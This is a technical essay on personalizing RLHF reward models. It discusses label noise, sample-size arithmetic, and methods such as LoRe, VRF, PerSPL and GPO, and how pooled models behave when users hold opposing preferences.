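Pairs in TL;DR vary a lot in difficulty. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two pairs that each received 22 votes. Voters split 11 to 11 between two similar summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 chose a clear summary over a garbled one for a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two answers.

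An 11–11 vote could come from 22 people with no preference or from two groups of 11 with firm, opposing preferences. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat their votes, while about half of those with no preference would switch.

The same idea gives a general test, which compares how often one person repeats a choice with how often two people make the same choice on the same pairs. If everyone has the same tastes and is equally careful, the two rates are equal. Otherwise, people agree with themselves more often than with each other, and the gap is twice the variance between people in their probability of choosing a given answer, averaged over pairs.

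TL;DR labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. If they also repeated their own choices about 72% of the time, there would be no sign of personal taste, whereas a rate of 85% would suggest real differences. The project's researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons first. This is some evidence of noise, since they may have been correcting oversights, although people can also give up a real preference during discussion.

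Differences in how carefully people label can also produce a gap. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical tastes, but Ana never flips a label and Ben flips 20% of his. They repeat 84% of their own choices on average but agree with each other on only 80%. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of personal preferences.

PRISM has no shared pairs to compare, but *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) defines a measure that doesn't need them, called label discrepancy. A reward model assigns one average log-probability to Ana's choices and another to Ben's. The label discrepancy is the largest absolute difference between these averages that any reward model in a chosen class can produce. The paper uses it to analyse what is lost when similar users share a model. Noise affects this measure too. If Ben flips more labels than Ana, or asked questions whose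 answers were harder to tell apart, the discrepancy will be above zero even when their tastes are the same.

### How many people judged each pair

The share of contested pairs also rises with the number of people who judge each pair, because each extra judge adds another chance of disagreement. The next table uses the same assumptions as the first noise example (identical tastes and 20% flipped labels) and varies only the number of judges.

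| Judges per pair | Contested | Highly contested | Average agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% | 84% (ties broken at random) |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 84% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 81% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% | 80% (ties broken at random) |

The contested share changes from row to row even though the people are the same, so contested shares from datasets with different numbers of judges aren't comparable. The rate at which two people agree is a better measure because it stays at 68% however many people judge each pair.

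This matters for TL;DR because *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave most comparisons to a single labeller, and a pair with only one label can't count as contested. Only about 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to check agreement and give feedback. Dong and colleagues don't report how many of their five labellers judged each pair.

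Their percentages probably describe the shared pool, or some part of it. If the 30% threshold applies to the people who judged a pair, every contested pair with two or three judges is also highly contested, because one dissenter is at least a third of the group. The gap between 49% and 27% would then mean that at least 22% of the counted pairs had four or five judges. The 179,000 samples are probably the whole dataset, since Bose and colleagues counted about 160,000 labels from 40 labellers.

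PersonalLLM is clearer. Its 333,000 samples match the product of 10,402 prompts, four pairs per prompt and eight users, which suggests that every user judged every pair.

Counting a person's own vote also inflates their agreement with the majority. If five people vote by coin toss, each agrees with the majority 69% of the time on average. Dong and colleagues treat 50% as random performance, which is correct only if the majority excludes the person's own vote. Including it makes minority users harder to find, especially in small panels.

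### Working out the headroom

Headroom is the gap between the accuracy ceiling and the accuracy of the best pooled predictor. Dong and colleagues' "room for personalization" is similar, but it uses the consistency of people's choices instead of the ceiling.

Suppose people repeat 82% of their choices. The bounds in the previous section then put the ceiling between 82% and 90%. If the best available pooled model predicts 72% of held-out choices correctly, the headroom is 10 to 18 points. The repeat rate and the model's score should come from the same kind of pairs, because testing people on easy pairs and the model on hard ones would make the headroom look too large.

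On synthetic data with perfect consistency, the maximum accuracy is 100%. Dong and colleagues' pooled models reached 74% on PersonalLLM and about 50% on P-SOUPS, so the possible gains from personalization are about 26 and 50 points. Calculating the possible gain on TL;DR would require a repeat test. Dong and colleagues report that the actual gains closely followed the possible gains, but they had only three datasets, and the possible gain was unknown for one of them.

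Headroom is an upper limit on what personalization can add. It usually overstates the gain because it includes errors that a better pooled model would fix, where the current one mispredicts what most people want. Only personalization can fix the errors that occur because a person differs from the majority. In the first noise example, the ceiling is 80%, so a pooled model at 72% has 8 points of headroom. The five people in that example want the same things, so a better pooled model could gain all 8 points without personalization.

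The pooled model probably makes a lot of ordinary errors on TL;DR. Always predicting the majority's choice would match the five labellers 81 to 87% of the time, but the pooled model matched them only 64% of the time. A reward model that Dong and colleagues hadn't trained on this dataset did slightly better, at 65%. The gap of about 20 points between these models and the majority's choice is a rough estimate, because each labeller's own vote counts toward the majority, which inflates the 81 to 87%, and the shared pairs may differ from the test pairs. Still, a personalized method could gain several points on TL;DR just by learning better what makes a good summary.

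If several people judged each pair, their votes can put an upper limit on the personal share. The limit comes from measuring how often each person's choice matches the majority vote of everyone else. That majority uses no information about the person's taste, so an ideal pooled predictor should do at least as well. If the match rate is 78% in the example with 10 to 18 points of headroom, at least 6 of those points are ordinary error, and personalization can add at most 4 to 12.

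With few judges, this method still overestimates the personal share, because a majority of four votes is a noisy estimate of what most people want. In the first noise example, that majority matches a person's choice only 74% of the time, while an ideal pooled predictor would reach 80%. More judges per pair would narrow the difference.

### Disagreement depends on the answers on offer

None of these measures can detect a preference that the answers gave people no chance to express. If both replies are secular, for example, the measures miss Ana's preference for the faith reply. A low contested share can therefore mean either that people have similar tastes or that the answers were too similar to reveal their differences.

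Zollo and colleagues tried to avoid this in PersonalLLM by using only strong models, so that no answer would be obviously better than the rest. Disagreement also depends on the prompt. Their simulated users spread their votes more widely on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on questions starting with "who", "when" or "where".

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues studied the problem by surveying 15,000 adults in nationally representative samples from five countries. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a toast. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked one of four answers for each. On most prompts, the answers differed along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic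 and physical security, to self-expression. One answer stood at each end, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a default answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B.

People's average scores varied widely on both scales in every country. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the models' answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular and self-expressive ends. They took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at or above both.

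That comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, so an average American had only five or six choices left, or about three per scale. If people picked at random among the other three answers, about 30% of them would land within a sixth of either end of a scale after three choices. The models' averages cover all the prompts and are much steadier, so some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models is noise.

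The evidence about sets of answers doesn't have this problem. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. This means 85% of sets lacked a traditional answer, slightly above the range of 60 to 80% mentioned earlier. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help. Asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the shares with traditional and survival-oriented answers to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

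To see whether this affects learning, the researchers built three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's prompts. The first came from a single model writing each answer independently, the second was PRISM's original answers from many models, and the third came from negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o chose the answers that best fitted one value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on those choices. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, after direct preference optimization, gave an answer that fitted the value better than the original model's. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

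| Value in the labels | One model, independent answers | PRISM's original answers | Negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was a small model that received examples of survival values in its prompt. GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results for all three sets, so its dual role can't easily explain the difference. The evidence covers only these two scales, and the labels followed one value at a time, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for real people, whose tastes are mixed and noisy.

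Community Alignment uses the same approach. The researchers told annotators to rely only on their own opinion, and favoured kinds of prompts on which people had differed most in the survey. These choices make the dataset good for finding differences in taste, but its disagreement is likely to be higher than in ordinary use, so headroom measured on it may overstate the gain for a typical assistant. A product would also need to offer answers as varied as those in the dataset before it could act on the preferences it had learned.

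## Learning from few labels per person

Each person usually provides only a few choices to learn from, even when people's preferences differ widely. Every personalized method therefore needs a rule for how much weight to give those choices when they conflict with what most people want.

### Trusting the person or the crowd

A model fitted only to Ana's labels has little bias, because nothing pulls it toward other people's tastes. But its variance is high, so another small set of choices from Ana could have produced quite a different model. A model fitted to thousands of labels pooled from many people is stable, but it is wrong about Ana wherever she differs from the average, and more data from other people won't fix that bias.

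The standard compromise is shrinkage, a weighted average of the estimate from a person's own labels and the population average. Suppose we want to know how often Ana prefers the more detailed of two answers. The population average is 60%, and people's true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ana picks the detailed answer 4 times out of 10. The weight on her own labels that minimizes expected squared error is n / (n + 23), where n is the number of labels she gave. The 23 is the average variance of a single choice (0.23) divided by the variance between people (0.01).

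With 10 labels, the weight is 30% and the estimate is 54%, so the model still predicts that Ana will choose the detailed answer. If she had picked it 400 times out of 1,000, the weight would be 98% and the estimate 40%, so the model would predict the shorter one.

The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the root mean square across people, in percentage points).

| Labels from the person | Own labels only | Population average only | Shrunk estimate |
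|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

With fewer than 23 labels, relying only on a person's own choices is worse on average than ignoring them. The break-even point would be 5 labels if people's rates varied by 20 points instead of 10, and 95 if they varied by 5. These counts are for estimating a single number, and a reward model has to estimate many, so it needs far more labels.

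Shrinkage also improves estimates for the average person but worsens them for unusual people. For someone whose true rate is 30%, the shrunk estimate from 10 labels is typically off by 21 points, compared with about 14 for an estimate from their own labels alone.

### Too few labels to test

A personalized model may fail to beat a pooled one because it had too few training labels to learn well, or because there were too few test labels to measure its performance reliably.

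Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 test pairs per person on PRISM. If a model predicts 9 of 15 correctly, its accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 15), or about 13 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points either way, from 35 to 85%, which ranges from worse than guessing to very good. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 1,000 test pairs from that person.

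Comparing two models takes even more data. Suppose the pooled model's true accuracy is 60% and the personalized model's is 63%, and we test each on a separate sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

Scoring both models on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. Only the pairs that exactly one model gets right help to separate the models, and only those pairs add noise to the comparison. If the personalized model alone is right on 9% of pairs and the pooled model alone on 6%, the calculation becomes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 1,300 pairs in total. If the shares are 4% and 1%, a little over 400 pairs are enough.

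Those 1,300 pairs can come from many people, for example 87 people with 15 pairs each. The result is then an average gain, which doesn't show whether Ana benefits. The calculation assumes that the true gain is the same for everyone. If it varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the test needs about 175 people with 15 pairs each. Even with 150 pairs each, it would need about 96 people. So testing the average gain mainly requires more people, whereas learning one person's taste requires more labels from that person.

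If the people and test pairs stay the same, repeating the experiment with different random seeds measures how much the result depends on randomness in training, but not how much it would change with other people.

### How methods handle new users

Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs from each. They compared GPO, which reads the new user's pairs as context, with two simpler approaches. The first applies the unchanged reward model of the existing user with the most similar preferences. The second trains the pooled model further with one pass through the new user's pairs. As a reference, they used separate reward models trained on the complete data, about 100,000 pairs.

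GPO did much better than the simpler approaches and came close to the reference models, but using the most similar user's model barely beat using the pooled one. A model can exceed the reference, which Dong and colleagues call a theoretical upper bound. Their Personalized RM, which also learns from other users, beat separate models by up to 6% on existing users.

Borrowing may have failed because there were so few users to borrow from. This version of PersonalLLM has eight users, each based on a different reward model, so even the most similar one could be a poor match. Thirty pairs are also too few to choose a match reliably. If two users agree on 70% of 30 pairs, the 95% interval for their true agreement extends about 16 percentage points either way. A service with millions of users would have closer matches, but also more users who agreed with the newcomer by chance.

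The bigger limitation is that these users are synthetic and perfectly consistent. When repeat labels agree 68% of the time, the simplest noise model implies that each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. Such a label carries at most 0.28 bits of information about the true preference, compared with 1 bit for a perfect label, so 30 perfect labels can carry more information than 100 noisy ones.

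GPO has done less well with real people. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it in *PerSPL*. With 50 pairs from each new labeller in Reddit TL;DR, it reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for a pooled model. With 12 pairs per new user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, GPO scored 77.7% and the pooled model 78.1%. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that few-shot adaptation never beat the shared model.

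### Sharing a few scoring functions

LoRe assumes that each person's taste is a mixture of a few shared scoring functions. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* analyzes how much data this assumption can save. Its method takes d numbers describing an answer and learns a shared function that condenses them to k numbers, with k much smaller than d. Each person then has k weights.

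Suppose 1,500 people give 19 labels each, roughly as in PRISM, and the shared function is linear, with d = 4,096 and k = 5. Fitting a separate linear model to each person means estimating about 6.1 million numbers from 28,500 labels. Sharing the function reduces this to about 28,000 numbers, with 5 × 4,096 for the function and 5 × 1,500 for the weights. There is still only about one label per number, but each person's own labels now have to determine 5 numbers instead of 4,096.

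The paper proves an upper bound on the reward a person loses because the system acts on estimated preferences. For N people with n labels each, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a small regularization term, the linear case gives

loss ≤ C × √( k × (dk + Nk) / (N × n) + k / n )

C depends partly on how well the compared answers cover those the system should write. The dk term comes from learning the shared function. It is divided by N × n because everyone's labels help to learn that function, so adding people makes it smaller. But the term for learning one person's weights depends only on n, however many other people take part. The paper also proves that in the worst case no method can get the loss below a constant times √(k / n). Halving that minimum takes four times as many labels from the same person.

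These guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that every person's true reward is a mixture of the same k functions and that people's weights are spread well across all of them. If almost no one in the training data cares about faith, the model has little data to learn a function for it, and a newcomer like Ana can't give weight to a function the model never learned.

A simpler option is to sort people into K groups and fit one model to each. The paper's bound for this method shows the same bias-variance trade-off. With more groups, the people in each are more alike, so bias falls, but there are more models to fit, so variance rises.

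The experiment used the five most prolific TL;DR labellers, each with 5,373 training comparisons and 1,238 validation comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the versions with individual weights and with two groups both beat the pooled model by a statistically significant margin over three runs. Versions that also trained the upper layers of the language model did better than those that kept it frozen. This is evidence that sharing can work for real people who each provide thousands of labels, but it doesn't show that sharing works with 19 labels per person.

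### Keeping track of uncertainty

LoRe fits one set of weights to each person, whether they gave 3 labels or 300. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents a method, VRF, that instead represents each person as a probability distribution. An encoder turns each choice the person made into an estimate with a variance, and VRF averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, an estimate of 0.8 with variance 0.1 and one of 0.2 with variance 0.4 combine to 0.68, with variance 0.08.

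VRF represents the shared preference styles as distributions too, and gives more weight to the styles closest to a person's own distribution. It then moves a prediction toward 50% when the styles with substantial weight disagree about the two answers. Suppose a person has equal weights on two styles, one favouring answer A by 3 points and the other favouring B by 1. On average, they favour A by 1 point, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing A, but VRF lowers that chance to 65%. The adjustment never changes which answer the model favours, so it can affect accuracy only through its effect on training.

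VRF's encoder processes each choice separately, and the combined variance depends only on the individual variances. Two contradictory choices can therefore reduce it as much as two that agree, so the variance doesn't measure how consistent a person is. In effect, VRF assumes that the encoder can detect an unreliable choice from the content of the answers.

The tests used both real people's choices and synthetic ones. On PRISM, VRF averaged 61.8% across existing and new users, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model and 60.0% for LoRe. On TL;DR, with 150 labels per existing user, VRF scored 62.9% and the pooled model scored 60.9%. VRF's gain over the pooled model was larger for the most diverse PersonalLLM users, at 95.3% compared with 90.4%.

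It isn't clear how much of the gain on real people came from personalization. Among new PRISM users, VRF's lead over the best rival method was largest, at 1.9 points, when each user supplied only one pair. If the lead came from learning individual tastes better, we might expect it to grow with more pairs. Better shared scoring functions could instead explain a lead after one pair.

There is better evidence that VRF makes the predicted probabilities more realistic. On PRISM, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.4 points to 2.7. On TL;DR, it fell from 13.5 points to 7.6 with 100 labels per existing user, but rose slightly with 150, from 11.6 to 12.2.

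### Adding unlabelled answers

Answers are easy to generate, but each preference label takes someone's time. PerSPL, the method of Xu, Wei and colleagues, uses a personalized model to predict whether each person would like unlabelled answers, then trains on the confident predictions.

A single threshold may not separate liked answers from disliked ones, because pairwise training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but no threshold works for both because the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the chosen answer to the second. PerSPL therefore penalizes the square of each pair's average score. In this example, moving both averages to zero would give each chosen answer a score of 0.5 and each rejected answer a score of −0.5.

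For each person, PerSPL then uses the labelled pairs to convert scores into the probability that an answer was one the person chose. In the TL;DR experiments, it counts a probability above 0.8 as a like and one below 0.2 as a dislike, and skips everything in between. It retrains the model from scratch on the real labels and these guesses, then repeats the process with new guesses.

The table shows the results of testing each part on TL;DR with 20 existing labellers and 20 new ones. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over five runs.

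| Training | Existing, 100 labels | New | Existing, 150 labels | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.5 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Labels and centred scores | 69.4 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Labels and unlabelled answers | 63.7 | 68.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| All three | 70.7 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

With centred scores, the unlabelled answers added 1.3 and 1.8 points for existing users, but only 0.6 and 0.0 for new users, who have the fewest labels and most need the help. Without centring, they made the model much worse.

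The method assumes that the model's confident guesses are mostly right. If the model has misunderstood Ana, the labels it guesses for her will repeat the mistake. The method also works best when the unlabelled answers resemble the labelled ones. In a test on PersonalLLM with 20% of labels flipped, the gain was 3.2 points when the labelled and unlabelled answers came from the same language models, and 0.7 points when the unlabelled answers came from different ones.

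PerSPL also had the highest average accuracy on Chatbot Arena, at 82.0%, against 79.8% for LoRe and 79.2% for the pooled model. The test had 571 pairs from 38 people, or about 15 each, so the lead over LoRe is roughly 12 or 13 pairs. The reported 95% interval for that lead is 0.8 to 3.2 points, but it covers only variation across five training runs on the same people and test pairs. If the two models disagreed on 10% of pairs, the choice of test pairs alone would add about 2.6 points of uncertainty in either direction.

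PerSPL was also not tested without the unlabelled answers on Chatbot Arena, so we can't tell whether those answers produced its lead there. On TL;DR, they contributed little to its lead. With 100 labels per existing user, PerSPL beat LoRe by 5.4 points for those users, while the version trained on labels alone beat LoRe by 4.2 points.

### Starting from named features

Another way to reduce variance is to decide in advance what a person might care about. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives every user the same short questionnaire, with several possible answers to each question. GPT-4o generates 20 features, such as how much humour an answer contains, using the questions and answers but not anyone's choices. A small language model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The method then learns only 20 weights for each person, set to make that person's choices as probable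 as possible, and doesn't need data from other users.

The experiments used two datasets. In ELIP, eight user profiles choose among four explanations of everyday questions, and in DnD, ten fantasy characters choose among three actions. The experiments compared the method with a reward model whose parameters were all trained for each user. Both approaches used the same language model, which has about 4 billion parameters.

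| Dataset | Training questions | Full reward model, training / test accuracy | 20 weights, training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIP | 50 | 99.6% / 72.0% | 80.6% / 75.3% |
| DnD | 64 | 96.0% / 63.9% | 75.3% / 69.4% |

The full model clearly has high variance. It fits nearly all of its training choices but predicts new ones less well than the model with 20 weights. On ELIP, the smaller model kept its accuracy with as few as 16 questions.

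However, no real person took part. GPT-4o wrote the possible answers, picked the one each user would prefer, and proposed the features. The features therefore probably match the reasons behind these choices more closely than they would match a real person's reasons. If Ana cares about something outside the 20 features, more labels from her can't make up for the missing feature. The prediction test also didn't include a pooled model for comparison. Thonet and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work.

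### Choosing which questions to ask

If a person will answer only 10 questions, it helps to choose questions that reveal a lot about their preferences. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) describes a person by weights on a few known attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Its method, AMPLe, starts by treating all possible weights as equally likely. For each question, it looks for a pair of answers where about half of the weights it still considers likely favour each answer, so either choice counts against the other half. If the person's choices were perfectly reliable, 10 such questions would narrow the possible weights to about a thousandth of the original range.

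People make mistakes, so AMPLe doesn't rule out any weights completely. With an assumed error rate of 20%, it multiplies the probability of weights that fit the user's answer by 0.8 and of those that don't by 0.2. Later answers can then correct a mistake. In tests with simulated users, responses based on AMPLe's estimates won 76% of comparisons against responses based on the same procedure with random questions. But the scoring functions for the attributes were available from the start, and each user's weights stayed the same for every topic.

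This advantage could be smaller with real people, who may have no clear preference between the options in a pair that splits the possibilities evenly. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out that people give unreliable answers when two options are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar. Their model of how people respond accounts for this, so the method can avoid such pairs. They tested it on synthetic preferences, text summaries and a simulated robot.

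Other methods use data from earlier users to decide what to ask a new one. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) first learns which preferences tend to occur together, so that one answer can also change its predictions for questions it hasn't asked. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) chooses the comparisons that best reveal which earlier users a new user resembles. It then combines data from several of them, weighted by how likely each match is, instead of relying on one similar user as in the test by Dong and colleagues. Both methods assume that new users resemble earlier ones.

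In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), real participants answered 10 questions for each of two tasks about how a robot should carry a mug of coffee. But the researchers told them what to prefer: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. This kind of experiment can show whether people are able to communicate a known goal in a few answers. Learning someone's own taste in chatbot answers is harder, because the person may not have a settled preference and the researchers have no correct answer to check against.

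## Learning when people want opposite things

Most remedies for a shortage of labels borrow from other people, and borrowing can backfire when those people want the opposite.

### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of people always prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% always prefer B. In the example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), the 60% want direct answers and the 40% want careful caveats. A pooled Bradley-Terry model has one quantity to learn for this pair, the gap between the scores, g = r(A) − r(B). Its average penalty is

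L(g) = −0.6 × ln sigmoid(g) − 0.4 × ln(1 − sigmoid(g))

The penalty is smallest where its slope, sigmoid(g) − 0.6, equals zero. That happens when sigmoid(g) = 0.6, so

g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The model therefore scores A above B for everybody, which is right for every majority user and wrong for every minority user. More labels only bring the gap closer to 0.41. The average penalty at a gap of 0.41 is 0.673, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.693, so on this pair the training curve would look as if the model had learned almost nothing. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *MiCRo*: when choices come from several groups, the penalty of a single Bradley-Terry model has a lower bound, however flexible the model is, and this bound rises as the groups' choice probabilities move apart.

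A small gap in scores can produce a very one-sided assistant. Under the standard RLHF objective, the trained language model's odds of writing A instead of B are its original odds times exp(g / β), where g is the gap in scores and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. If 60% of people prefer A, then g = ln 1.5. With even original odds and β = 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model chooses A over B 98% of the time.

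The harm also grows with the number of traits. If people split 60/40 on each of three independent traits, such as directness, length and formality, only 22% of them are in the majority on all three. The pooled model gets at least one trait wrong for the other 78%.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input. In a pooled model, this includes the labeller's identity, the criterion they had in mind, the day of the week, and momentary errors of judgment.

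They prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any answer any score. The Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are two answers, but may not when there are three. Suppose the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

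| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so the pooled model ranks it first. The model's fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

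The ranking also depends on which answers the researchers compared. In this example, B overtakes A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each political group liked each option in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then looked for the same effect. Changing how often each pair of options was compared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

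Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons learns to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would help poorer students far more than it would bother the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The pooled model's ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every answer, but opposed tastes don't produce that kind of variation.

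Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. This produces a diagnostic, r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. They tried it on a dataset where labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure reflected the hidden criterion, even though the method was never given it. But careless labelling can also lower r². The method also doesn't learn which person wants what, so it can flag that people differ over the faith reply but can't offer that reply to Ana.

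### Eight methods compared

Dong and colleagues ran the main comparison of personalized methods on users with opposite preferences, using LLaMA-2-7B as the base model. The table shows each method's accuracy with the largest training set for each dataset.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
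| Pooled model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Conditional model (user ID before the prompt) | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate model for each person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 68% | 86% |

On P-SOUPS, where every profile has an exact opposite, Personalized RM beat the conditional model by 36 points. Dong and colleagues highlight a spread of this size. Personalized RM beat separate models by 6 points on both P-SOUPS and TL;DR, and by 2 points on PersonalLLM. The separate models did slightly worse than the pooled model on TL;DR, so much of the 6-point lead there may not come from personalization.

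The ranking on P-SOUPS changed with less data. With 1,000 training samples, separate models reached 74% and Personalized RM only 55%. With 10,000, Personalized RM led 83% to 79%. Sharing data normally helps most when labels are scarce, but here the shared part of the model first had to fit contradictory preferences from different users.

### Why more data did not help some methods

The conditional model and GPO scored between 49 and 51% on P-SOUPS whether they had 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 samples. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the methods' difficulty with strong disagreement, but that mostly restates the problem.

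Cancellation is a plausible mechanism. To predict these users, a model has to learn a feature, such as how technical an answer is, and also which side of it each user prefers. Until the model knows the sides, opposed users push its estimate of the feature in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel. Until it knows the feature, it can't work out the sides. More data from the same balanced mix repeats the same cancellation. A separate model avoids the problem because its one user always pushes the same way. (An ID that simply raises or lowers all of a user's scores is no help at all, because it drops out when the model compares two answers.)

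This account is incomplete, because Personalized RM also shares data and overcame the problem with 10,000 samples. GPO also reads a user's choices directly, so it should be able to distinguish users with opposite preferences. But *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models can read past choices and still miss which option the user preferred. The researchers trained small reward models to read a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons. Although the swapped history describes someone with the opposite taste, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

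The models did use the history. On UF-P-2, a dataset with two types of simulated user, adding the history raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%. But its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%, so it had probably learned a shortcut, such as recognizing users by the questions they had asked before.

Wang and colleagues also reran GPO and VPL on three synthetic datasets. Both scored 50 to 51% on the two where the pooled model was at chance. On the third, where the pooled model reached 58%, GPO got 55 to 57% and VPL 58 to 59%. So in these tests the two methods did better than chance only where there was a common preference to learn. (One of the datasets at chance was a version of PersonalLLM. Dong and colleagues' pooled model scored 74% on theirs, so the two versions must contain quite different mixes of users.)

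VPL has a more specific fault. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that training can leave its user vector z with no information about the user, which turns VPL back into a pooled model. That probably happened in Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM test, where VPL and the pooled model had the same accuracy, to the nearest point, for all eight users. One can check for this by swapping every label in a user's history and comparing the encoder's vectors before and after the swap. In a toy dataset about pets, a working encoder reversed the sign of the vector's average, while a failed one returned almost the same vector. The proposed fix adds a training penalty that pushes the two vectors apart, but in Wang and colleagues' reruns the fixed version reached only 51 to 53% on UF-P-2.

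Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, adjusts a few of the model's weights for every past comparison so that answers resembling the chosen one score higher and answers resembling the rejected one score lower. Swapping all the labels exactly reverses the adjustment. P-TTT reached 74 to 75% on UF-P-2 and changed 78% of its correct predictions in the swap test. A higher swap-test figure isn't always better, because someone with opposite tastes in style would still dislike a garbled answer.

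### User 8

User 8, a simulated user in PersonalLLM, agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The methods performed very differently for this user.

| Method | User 8 | Lowest and highest among the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 35% | 58–86% |
| VPL | 35% | 58–86% |
| Conditional model | 36% | 69–85% |
| Personalized RM | 57% | 83–95% |
| Separate model for each person | 71% | 73–89% |
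| GPO | 81% | 46–84% |

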